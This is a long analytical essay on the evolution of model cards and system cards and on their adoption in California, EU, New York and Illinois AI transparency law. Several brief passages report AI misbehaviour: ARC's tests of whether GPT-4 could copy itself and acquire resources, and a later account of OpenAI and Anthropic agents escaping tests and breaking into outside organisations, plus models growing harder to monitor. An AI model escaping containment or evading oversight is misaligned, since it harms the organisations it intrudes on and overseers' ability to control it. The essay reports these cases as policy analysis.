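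*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, analysed 500 Hugging Face cards, concentrating on general-purpose models that anyone can download and modify. It found gaps in the cards' information about a model's ancestry, the origin of its alignment training and its observed behaviour. Hugging Face does have a metadata field that identifies the base model and can show whether the new model is a fine-tuned, compressed or merged version, but users cannot learn from it whether the base model's safety training survived the modification. The paper proposes linking cards to licences and acceptable use policies, since a card alone cannot bind anyone who downloads the model.

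### Attempts to get better cards

Developers might write fuller cards if doing so attracted users. To test whether it does, a Hugging Face employee on Liang's team wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team compared the models' average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added, and did the same for 92 similar models whose pages they left alone. Downloads of 16 of the models rose by 29 per cent, with no significant change in the comparison group. Downloads of the other 26, whose cards were added a week earlier, rose by 2.2 per cent, against 2.4 per cent in the comparison group.

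Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday hid the effect in the earlier batch, but the three weeks after the later upload included Thanksgiving too. The experiment doesn't establish whether a good card brings in users. Even a reliable gain in users would not be evidence of lock-in by itself, because a developer with a good card would benefit regardless of how many others had written one.

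Another approach is to remind developers while they work. Bhat and colleagues built DocML, an add-on for the notebook software in which many data scientists write code. It displays the card's headings beside the code, explains each one when the user points at it, and warns about empty sections before the user exports the card. Sixteen people spent about 40 minutes improving a model and its incomplete documentation, eight of them with DocML. Three of those eight added something about ethics, and none of the other eight did.

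The result is encouraging but weak. If three of the sixteen would have written about ethics anyway, all three would end up in the DocML group by chance one time in ten. Both groups had also just heard about the model card proposal, and Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory is a poor place to measure the effect of reminders.

### Cards drafted by language models

Language models can now write a whole model card. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) tried this on 48 popular models with unusually long cards. One of their tools sorts an existing card's text into the nine sections proposed in 2018, plus two new ones on usage and hardware requirements. The other writes a new card from the model's files and any research paper about it.

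The sorting tool invented material under *Ethical Considerations* in 15 of the 48 cards. In 10 cards, it copied the template's description of what belonged in that section, which a hurried reader could mistake for the section's actual content.

A panel of language models found no factual errors in 26 of the 48 cards written from scratch. One of the panel's two main judges was the model that had written the cards, so the true number may be lower. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but they still couldn't supply results for tests that nobody ran.

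*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of 2,541 reference cards for models and datasets, built partly by having three language models draft each entry independently. The drafts on ethics agreed closely, mainly because the sources contained so little on the subject that all three models wrote similar placeholder text. Automatic drafting could therefore fill the empty sections that Liang and colleagues counted without telling readers anything new, and a survey that only checks whether a section exists would show an improvement.

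Drafting tools make it easy to add new headings. Zhang and colleagues added sections on safety and generative capabilities to the older template by describing them in the instructions. A platform could do the same for millions of cards if developers had the information to put in the new sections.

### A shared container

The history of the Hugging Face card fits the first two parts of the test for lock-in fairly well. Puhlfürß and colleagues say the model card became popular because Hugging Face adopted it, and the site could presumably have given its README files a different label. Adoption then encouraged more adoption. For example, Toma and colleagues chose the 2018 template for their tools because so many recent studies had used it.

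The model card has persisted as a name, a file and a loose set of topics. A reporting standard would specify what every card must state, but Hugging Face publishes models with any card or none, and the contents of cards have changed considerably. Reporting results for combinations of groups, such as older women, was a central reason for inventing the format, yet 44 of the 48 long cards that Toma and colleagues sorted had no such results. All 48 included instructions for using the model, although the 2018 template had no section for them. Developers evidently added what their users wanted without coordinating the change.

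Lock-in is therefore a poor explanation for most of the missing safety information. A developer can use IBM's headings in a README today, or add a heading for misuse tests, without losing anything on Hugging Face. The evidence fits better with developers wanting to choose what they disclose, since they have adopted the format but written little under the awkward headings. Some of the gaps are probably due to a lack of time or data. An expert can write up known facts in 40 minutes, but testing a model separately on many groups takes much longer, and a hobbyist may have no suitable data.

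The metadata is a better candidate for lock-in. Each model with a completed licence field makes the site's licence filter more useful, which gives the next developer more reason to complete the field. In Arthur's terms, *r* is positive. Hugging Face's guide describes no equivalent field for misuse tests, although developers can report the results as benchmark scores. A developer who has tested whether a model helps with cyberattacks therefore gets no search advantage comparable to appearing under the licence or language filter.

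## How system cards became the release document of frontier developers

While hobbyists were publishing model cards on Hugging Face, large companies were building products that combined several models, and a card for one model could not explain how such a product worked. Meta published its first system card on 23 February 2022, for the system that ranks posts in an Instagram feed. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) explained that the same image classifier might flag harmful posts in one product and help choose posts to recommend in another, so readers needed to know about the whole product.

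Meta wrote its card for ordinary users as well as experts. It warned that such a card would soon go out of date because the company kept changing its systems, and that too much detail could help attackers. People had already been using Instagram for years, so Meta had no release decision to defend.

OpenAI used the same name for a document with a different purpose. *Tracing the Evolution of Information Transparency for OpenAI’s GPT Models* (Xu and Mustafaraj, 2024) traces the company's documents back to ordinary model cards for GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. In 2022 OpenAI published a system card for DALL·E 2, which makes images from written descriptions, while offering the system only as a preview. A press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, contrasts this with GPT-3, which OpenAI had supplied to selected businesses while scholars were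 still testing it for bias. OpenAI also warned that even a harmless preview of DALL·E 2 could encourage others to invest in similar technology. The nine sections of the 2018 model card have no obvious place for a warning about the effects of a release.

### What the GPT-4 card kept and added

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) credits OpenAI's next major card, the *GPT-4 System Card* of March 2023, with helping to establish the modern genre. In a footnote to the card, OpenAI said it took inspiration from both model cards and system cards.

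OpenAI kept several features of the model card. It described limitations, devoted a section to bias and unequal service, and advised developers on how to use the model responsibly. It also compared versions of GPT-4 from before and after most of the safety work, much as Mitchell and colleagues had compared versions of their toxicity classifier. But OpenAI withheld almost everything about the training data, the model's size and its energy use, citing competition and safety. These omissions went well beyond the exceptions in the 2018 template.

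The largest addition was red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its flaws. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and eventually used more than 50, from fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity and law. One of them connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a chemical synthesis planner and a tool for checking suppliers' catalogues, and used them together to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. The drug was a harmless stand-in, but the same method might have worked for a dangerous compound. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without help, and concluded that it probably could not yet.

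OpenAI also described the measures it had taken to reduce these risks. It had removed some erotic text from the training data, trained the model to refuse certain requests, and built classifiers to detect misuse. Xu and Mustafaraj count 17 pages on safety challenges in the 30-page card, compared with about a page and a half on limitations in the GPT-3 report.

OpenAI gave much less detail on the third addition, its reasons for release. Under the heading "Deployment Preparation", it wrote that its decision balanced reducing risk, enabling good uses and learning from deployment. It had also asked forecasters how the launch might affect competition between AI companies. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the pressure to race, but OpenAI went ahead in March. Xu and Mustafaraj found no clear explanation for that decision. They thought OpenAI had explained its reasoning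 better in 2019, when it published a separate report on its decision to release GPT-2 in stages.

OpenAI sorted the risks into twelve categories and seems to have foreseen that the list might persist. It said the list was not meant to be the best possible one, but admitted that saying this "doesn’t prevent it from valorizing some perspectives". It also thought its way of recruiting red teamers favoured risks that already concerned academics and AI companies.

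### Copying and public promises

A developer's own earlier cards are the easiest for it to copy. OpenAI's *GPTV System Card*, which covers GPT-4's ability to interpret images, has the same heading, "Deployment Preparation", and repeats the footnote about model cards and system cards word for word. The footnote appears again in the *DALL·E 3 System Card*. The newsletter Free Systems keeps an index of recent models that lists nine from OpenAI between April 2025 and September 2026, or about one every two months. A team releasing models that often has good reason to start from the previous card.

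Other companies adopted the format and changed it. In its card for Claude 4, Anthropic explained its release decision much more fully than OpenAI had for GPT-4. Anthropic's policy requires stronger protections, called ASL-3, once a model could seriously help someone make weapons such as biological ones. Its tests neither established nor ruled out that Claude Opus 4 had reached this threshold, so Anthropic released the model with those protections. According to Samadi, this explanation is more informative than a verdict of safe or unsafe because readers can see how the uncertainty affected the decision.

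Governments then asked companies to commit to similar disclosures. In July 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and nine more companies signed later. One commitment was to report publicly on new models. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides it into seven items: capabilities, limitations, appropriate uses, inappropriate uses, safety evaluations, societal risks, and the adversarial testing behind the decision to deploy. The 2018 model card already covered limitations and uses. The other items resemble the GPT-4 card, which OpenAI had published four months earlier, though this doesn't prove that officials copied it.

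The first seven companies promised reports only for models more powerful than anything yet released, so a company that improved its own model but stayed behind a competitor did not have to report on it. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model, but it did not set up any way to monitor compliance. When Wang and colleagues checked public evidence up to the end of 2024, the 16 companies satisfied 53 per cent of the items on average, with OpenAI at 83 per cent and Apple at 13 per cent.

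In Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies promised to be open about how they tested their models and to explain outsiders' role in the testing. They could still withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". As with the 2018 template, the companies first judged for themselves when an exception applied.

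These promises made publishing nothing riskier, because critics could now quote a company's own words against it. A company without a report also looks worse when its competitors have all published one, so Arthur's *r* was probably positive here too.

### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without publishing a model card or system card. It called the model its most capable yet and said that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". When *Fortune* asked about the missing documentation, a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, replied on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The report still had not appeared a week later, when *Fortune* published the story (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

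Google had signed the White House commitments, a similar code agreed by the G7 countries in October 2023, and the Seoul commitments. It had just advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as better than its rivals, so it could hardly argue that the model was too weak to be covered. It had some room to argue about timing, because the White House wording that Nolan and Kahn quote lists what a report should contain but gives no deadline. The journalists called the omission an "apparent violation".

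They also asked whether Google had given the model to the British or American government's AI safety institute for testing. Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute, but it did not answer the question about this one, despite having promised in Seoul to explain the role of outside evaluators.

Companies besides Google also fell short that spring. OpenAI had released Deep Research, a tool that writes reports from online sources, weeks before publishing its system card. Meta published a safety report for Llama 4 that critics thought was too short and vague. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, said companies unable to keep such basic promises were releasing models too quickly, and that legislators should impose requirements companies could not avoid.

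Google later published both a model card and a technical report. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes them as significantly delayed and says the delay drew scrutiny from British lawmakers. The pressure to publish evidently had limits, since Google launched a leading model without a report and went weeks before publishing one.

In this episode, journalists needed no technical knowledge to see that a whole document was missing, and they could name the promise this broke. A test missing from a published card would have been much harder to spot. Such criticism therefore gives companies a stronger reason to publish something than to make it informative.

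### Longer cards with little in common

The GPT-4 card was already far longer than the one or two pages originally proposed, and Samadi reports that the Claude 4 card runs to 124 pages. In September 2026, Campsie, Hall and wisdom collected 22 model and system cards for Free Systems, totaling about 476,000 words (*Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, 2026). At 250 words a minute, reading them all would take almost 32 hours. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, and Anthropic's were the longest.

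The companies have also divided up the material in different ways:

| Company | Recent example | Form of the document |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | One system card of about 28,000 words |
| Anthropic | Claude 4, 2025 | One system card of 124 pages, tied to the company's safety policy |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, 2025 | A short model card, a separate report on severe risks and a supplement on test methods |
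| Meta | Muse Spark, 2026 | One long report with risk estimates before and after safeguards |
| xAI | Grok 4.6, August 2026 | The first extensive card for a Grok model |

Google's arrangement may be easier to use than one huge file if readers know about all three documents. In the short card, Google states that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach any of its "Critical Capability Levels", the thresholds at which it considers a model capable of severe harm. It defines those levels in the separate report, so someone who sees only the card doesn't learn what the model would have had to do to reach one.

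Meta's report on Muse Spark assesses risk both before and after safeguards, a useful distinction that many cards lack. Meta judged that the model's abilities in chemistry and biology probably put it in a high-risk category before safeguards, and that the safeguards reduced the risk to an acceptable level for use in Meta's own AI app. Readers can therefore distinguish what the model can do from what Meta expects its customers to get out of it, and can see that the decision to release depends heavily on the safeguards working.

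xAI had published something before Grok 4.6. In Mamirov and colleagues' comparison of recent documents, the one for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals, resistance to attack and dual-use risks, meaning that the same knowledge can serve good or harmful purposes. Meta emphasised energy use and community governance for Llama 4, while OpenAI wrote the most about safety tests for GPT-5.

This variety dates back to at least 2023. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* compares documents from that year, when Meta reported that 67 per cent of LLaMA's training data came from one filtered collection of web pages and 4.5 per cent from GitHub. For LLaMA 2, released later that year, Meta mentioned only a new mix of publicly available sources. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) found that sections, measurements and categories of risk differed so much between companies that buyers would struggle to compare their systems.

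Campsie and colleagues found the same problem with test results. Companies often chose different tests, and even when two used the same one, they might have run different parts of it or given their models different amounts of time to think. Two long cards could therefore have very few comparable results. Some of this variation is reasonable, since companies design new tests when models reach top scores on the old ones or when a new danger appears.

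Eight years after Mitchell and colleagues proposed a short model card, the cards had grown too long to compare, and outside readers had started making shorter versions for themselves. Campsie and colleagues condensed the cards into illustrated trading cards, in the style of Pokémon, with a few scores and a sentence or two on each model's strengths.

### How outsiders score the documents

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is an annual scorecard run by researchers at Stanford and other universities. (A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks.) *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, with one point for each sufficient disclosure. Thirty-four questions cover the resources used to build the model, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use after release.

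The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new questions, made many of the old ones stricter and left only nine unchanged. They also added four companies, all of which finished in the bottom half. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 and withheld both in 2025.

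Two of the questions reward companies for publishing a document on release day. To get the point for evaluating capabilities, a company must test its model before release and publish the results with the model. Twelve of the 13 companies did this, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) met the same condition for risks. Google, whose entry was Gemini 2.5, did not. Wan and colleagues suggest that fewer companies published risk results because good capability results help to sell a model, whereas published risks could be used against the company in court.

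The index also shows how far release documents have moved from the 2018 model card template, whose first heading was *Model Details*. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on the four questions about basic information, such as the model's size, architecture and the other models it depends on. These questions are harder than those in the 2018 template, but a reader might reasonably expect to find an answer to at least one of them in a card of many thousands of words.

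Being scored can persuade companies to publish more. In 2024, companies released new information on an average of 16.6 questions each, mostly in reports written for the index. Wang and colleagues had found that 11 of 16 companies disclosed nothing about how they protected their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. A year later, Wan and colleagues found that eight of 13 disclosed something about this, partly because they were asked to for the index. The two groups of companies differ, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

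The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses what companies do about safety as well as what they disclose. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta a D+, and xAI an F. Grok 4.6 and its longer card came out two months after that cutoff, so they could not have improved xAI's grade.

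Model cards are part of the evidence for these grades, so a company that tests carefully but publishes little may get a worse grade than its work deserves. To fill some of the gaps, the institute surveyed the nine companies about topics such as whistleblowing, outside testing and internal deployment, and five replied. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, so the grades are best read as informed opinions.

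Both indexes put pressure on companies to publish, but the pressure seems to weaken well before companies disclose everything. The 2025 transparency index includes five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All five finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one.

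### Lock-in or company discretion

The system card meets the first part of the test for lock-in reasonably well. OpenAI could have kept explaining its release decisions in separate reports, as it had for GPT-2. Instead, it combined the reasons with the test results, under a name that Meta had recently given to a guide for Instagram users. The promises, press criticism and scorecards that followed are good evidence for the second part, which requires a process that makes each company more likely to publish because others do.

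The third part, persistence after a better option is known, is harder to support. Meta went from a thin report on Llama 4 to a detailed one on Muse Spark in little more than a year. xAI expanded its card, and Google split its material into three. None of them had to wait for competitors to make the same change.

The range of scores also suggests that companies have a choice. IBM scored 95 on the transparency index, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Wan and colleagues conclude that differences in openness mostly reflect how much each company cares about it. This may be a little too simple, because secrecy is worth more to some companies than to others. The three highest scorers, including IBM, all sell to businesses. A company facing copyright lawsuits over its training data, or spending heavily to stay ahead of rivals, would lose more by answering the same questions.

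The strongest evidence for discretion is that fewer companies took part after they were offered a common format. For the 2024 index, the researchers asked developers to fill in a standard report covering all 100 questions, and 14 did. Competitors were answering the same questions at the same time, so no company had to move first. If lock-in were the main obstacle, participation should have grown once the format existed. In 2025, however, the researchers approached 23 companies and only seven submitted reports. According to Stanford CRFM (2025), the research centre that publishes the index, the seven included Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, while the researchers had to write the reports for Anthropic and xAI themselves. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another thought this kind of transparency unsuitable for a business that sells to other businesses.

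The lack of shared tests is the most plausible remaining case of lock-in. A company that reports the same tests for each new model can show how much its models have improved, and it would lose that record by switching to a common set. Readers would get most of the benefit of a switch, and only if other companies switched too. However, Campsie and colleagues point out that harder tests keep replacing the ones that models have mastered, which breaks the record anyway. Companies could agree on common replacements when this happens, but so far they have mostly chosen their own.

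## How laws adopted the existing formats

A legislature can make every company change its documents at once, which no single developer can do. But legislators writing rules for frontier developers have mostly let them keep their existing documents. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, names both system cards and model cards. The European Union's AI Act also names model cards, but only in a passage about other open-source software. The documents it requires from companies like OpenAI have different names, and most never reach the public.

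### California's release report

SB 53 became a disclosure bill in July 2025, when its author added duties for the largest AI companies. His press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, credits the recommendations of an expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom had convened. The law applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as large and have extra duties.

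Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report needs seven items:

- the developer's website
- a way for people to contact the developer
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
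- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

Most of these would fit under *Model Details* and *Intended Use* in the 2018 model card. None concerns test results, training data or known limitations. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold could comply in about fifty words by giving a web address, an email address, a date, the words "English", "text" and "general assistance", and a sentence forbidding illegal use.

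Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps they took to follow their own safety framework. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. These summaries add to the 2018 template, which had no prompt for outside evaluators or for the results of a safety review. But the developer's own framework determines which assessments it has to summarise, and the law sets no minimum length or level of detail. The law also leaves out smaller harms, including the unequal error rates that Mitchell and colleagues designed the model card to expose.

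Under the next clause, a developer complies if it publishes the information "as part of a larger document, including a system card or model card". OpenAI can therefore add a few items to a card it already planned to publish. The word "including" makes the card an example, so a technical report or a long blog post would also comply.

The law probably affects timing more than content. Google took weeks to publish a report on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, and could argue that the White House commitments set no deadline. A large developer that launched a frontier model today without a report would be breaking California law from the first day, and could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

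### What California keeps out of the release report

Large developers must also publish a frontier AI framework, which describes their general approach to risk and covers all their frontier models. They must review it at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The framework covers ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the company's response to serious incidents.

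As with Google's documents on Gemini 3 Pro, a reader may need the framework to learn what a threshold in the release report means.

The framework must explain how the company manages the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company sends summaries of its assessments of these risks to California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, but it does not have to publish them. The public can therefore learn how a company plans to assess these risks without learning what it found.

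Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This is stricter than the 2018 template, which let a developer write "Proprietary" without further explanation. However, the rule covers only information that a developer included and then removed, not information it never wrote down.

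SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This should make developers' published statements more reliable, but it may also make them vaguer, since a company's lawyers will find a general sentence easier to defend than a specific one.

### Europe's separate documents

The AI Act's only reference to model cards relevant to this history is in Recital 89. Recitals explain the purpose of a European law but are not binding. This one says that developers of free and open-source tools and components should be encouraged to use "widely adopted documentation practices, such as model cards and data sheets". It expressly excludes general-purpose AI models, so it covers someone who shares an image classifier on Hugging Face but not OpenAI or Anthropic when they release a chatbot.

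One reason legislators gave for recommending these formats was that many people already used them, which is how a self-reinforcing process would work. The reinforcement is weak, though, because a developer who ignores the recommendation loses nothing.

The binding requirements are spread over several documents with different readers:

| Document | Who prepares it | Main contents | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
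| Annex IV documentation | Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants | Purpose, design, data, testing, risk management, monitoring after launch | Regulators |
| Annex XI, section 1 | Providers of general-purpose models | Tasks, architecture, training process, data, computing and energy use | The EU's AI Office |
| Annex XI, section 2 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones | Evaluation methods and results, adversarial testing, system architecture | The AI Office |
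| Annex XII information | Providers of general-purpose models | Tasks, use policy, size, inputs and outputs, software needed, data | Companies building on the model |
| Training-content summary | Providers of general-purpose models | Main sources of training data | The public |

Only the last of these has to be public. Mitchell and colleagues' short card and the very long cards frontier developers now publish are both meant to serve every kind of reader with a single document. The EU instead splits the information by reader, so a company can tell a regulator things it would not tell a competitor.

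The information for customers listed in *Annex XII* includes the model's architecture and number of parameters. Six companies had received a zero on the 2025 transparency index for not disclosing basic facts of this kind. The list has no entry for test results or known limitations, though both were central to the model card.

The EU's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) partly fills this gap. It lets customers request further information they need to understand a model's capabilities and limitations, and the provider normally has 14 days to answer. The Code is a voluntary set of commitments that general-purpose model providers can use to show that they are following the Act, although signing it doesn't prove that they are.

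The same chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, which covers Annex XII and section 1 of Annex XI. Providers who sign the chapter may fill in the Form or record the same information another way. They must keep the information up to date and retain old versions until ten years after the model went on the market. They provide the information to the AI Office on request and give customers the parts meant for them. The Code encourages signatories to consider making some or all of the information public but does not require it.

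Signatories of the Code's Safety and Security chapter report their safety evaluations separately, in a model report they send to the AI Office for each model with systemic risk. The report sets out their risk assessment, their safeguards and their reasons for releasing the model. They need to publish a summary only to the extent that it helps to assess or reduce those risks. The report covers similar material to the safety half of a system card, but its first reader is an official who can demand more information.

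Annex IV gives the clearest evidence that European law has not simply adopted the old formats. In *TechOps*, Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025) reviewed model cards, system cards, FactSheets and similar templates, and concluded that none fully met Annex IV's requirements. For example, the templates did not follow a system through design, deployment and monitoring after launch. Lucaj and colleagues wrote three linked templates for the data, the model and the finished application, then tried them on a set of skin-tone images, a program that picks out human silhouettes in photos, and a safety system for construction sites. They had an interest in finding the old templates inadequate because they were offering new ones, but a 2018 model card does lack a heading for monitoring after launch.

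According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the EU has postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027 and for systems built into regulated products to August 2028, giving companies more time to prepare these documents.

### The AI Office starts asking questions

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and restrict access to a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a company with sales of €20 billion, 3 per cent would be €600 million, compared with California's $1 million.

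The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each was titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in Europe, had found the supervisors very cooperative until then, but now they expected companies to have their documents ready.

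Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described some of the Commission's questions to Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). They covered how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. If a company fails to answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

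OpenAI and Anthropic soon got more questions. In the summer, their AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into outside organisations, including Hugging Face. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. By late November, the Commission was asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

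An information request has an advantage over a form. The AI Office could read what it had, decide it was not enough, and ask about a problem that had only recently become prominent, which the reader of a published card cannot do. But the companies' answers go to the Commission, and outsiders may never see them.

The process may still end in a dispute over the law's reach. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations might open that month or in January, while the Commission said it was still assessing the replies. The AI Act exempts research, and both sets of incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter thought the incidents might still count as a failure of risk assessment, but lawyers had questioned this in October.

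Even without that dispute, officials depend heavily on what companies tell them. Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil society groups and researchers complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to be able to check such claims itself, including those about computing power and test results.

### New York and Illinois

Two other states have followed California. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, says legislators modelled the Illinois act on the California and New York laws.

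All three combine transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute. The think tank, which generally favours light regulation, approves of this and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

The Illinois law goes furthest on who does the checking. It requires large developers to have an independent auditor examine their safety practices every year, as Edinger (2026) explains in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*. Mitchell and colleagues had recommended such audits alongside model cards, but companies could adopt the card alone. Illinois has now combined the two, though the effect will depend largely on how much the auditors may see and publish.

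### Training-data summaries

Laws on training data specify the format more closely. California's Training Data Transparency Act, also in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their data in twelve categories. These include the types of data, how the developer acquired and cleaned it, whether it contains copyrighted or private material, and whether any of it is synthetic. The EU requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" and supplies a template.

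Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, finds the resulting disclosures vague. OpenAI's summary for California lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. A novelist could not tell from it whether OpenAI had used her books. In Europe, Euractiv reports, many companies had published only sketchy summaries or none by August, and the Commission wrote to those that had not published the form.

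Orr's main objection would apply even to a thorough list, because a list of contents does not explain the choices behind it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run web crawlers, programs that collect pages automatically. Outsiders don't know how these crawlers find new pages or which pages they collect first. Earlier research on crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions.

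Suppose two developers both report that they used "public web pages, filtered for quality". The first removed spam, while the second also removed everything its filter scored as informal writing, including most of the forum posts by teenagers and people writing in a second language. The two models might treat these groups quite differently, but the summaries would be identical. California asks developers the purpose of any cleaning, so the second developer could explain its filtering there, but "to improve quality" would probably be accepted.

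Orr thinks that more detail of the same kind would not make companies accountable. This seems too pessimistic when applied to some readers. The novelist wants to know whether her books are in the data, and she could find out from a full list of sources, whatever the company's reasons for including them. Orr is more convincing about bias, where the harm often comes from a filter or a labelling instruction that would not appear in a list of sources.

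Legislators already had a fuller format to draw on, the datasheet. Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset creators to read it before collecting any data. A company that writes a summary for the regulator after training its model can only describe what it has already done, and Orr argues that such documents make a messy series of decisions look orderly.

Section 1 of Annex XI requires providers to record their key design choices, the reasons for them, and how they obtained and selected their data. The AI Office can therefore request much of what Orr wants, while the public gets the summary.

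Companies also have reasons to prefer the short version. Orr notes that copyright lawsuits give them an incentive to say little. xAI challenged the Californian law in court, arguing that it would reveal trade secrets and force the company to speak. A federal court rejected the challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing. Being stuck with an old format doesn't explain the lawsuit, because xAI is objecting to disclosure and would presumably object at least as strongly to a better template.

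### A fixed form or any container

These laws arguably entrench the old formats. SB 53 gives system cards and model cards legal standing for the first time. Under it, developers still write the main public document and publish it at release, two practices that date from 2018. California needs a new act to add an eighth item to its list, whereas Hugging Face can add a heading to its template by editing one file. Because New York and Illinois modeled their laws on California's, any weakness in that law may now exist in all three states.

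The text of the laws mostly supports the other reading, that governments accept any format and specify some of the content. A Californian developer could drop the name "system card", rearrange every heading and still comply. European providers can ignore the Model Documentation Form as long as they record the required information. Where European legislators wanted more than the old templates offered, as in Annex IV, they wrote their own list of contents and left the format to others.

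Arthur's formula helps to separate the effect of a legal duty from lock-in. A fine for failing to publish is the same whether or not a company's competitors publish, so it changes the company's own payoff but not *r*. A legal duty can therefore make every developer publish a document without increasing the market's lock-in to one kind of document.

In at least one case, the EU is prescribing the form itself. Before using certain high-risk systems, some organisations will have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights, and Uuk reports that they will have to use the Commission's template once it is final. The Commission has invited organisations to try out a draft first, as Gebru and colleagues did with the datasheet. Testing matters more for a compulsory form than a voluntary one, because organisations will not be able to skip or rename a bad section.

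Elsewhere, officials could create path dependence through the summaries they accept. SB 53 does not define how detailed a "summary" has to be. If the state accepts two paragraphs from the first few companies, the others will have little reason to write ten pages, and an official who later asks for more will have to explain why two paragraphs used to be enough. Each short summary would then make the next one safer to publish, a kind of reinforcement the statute itself lacks.

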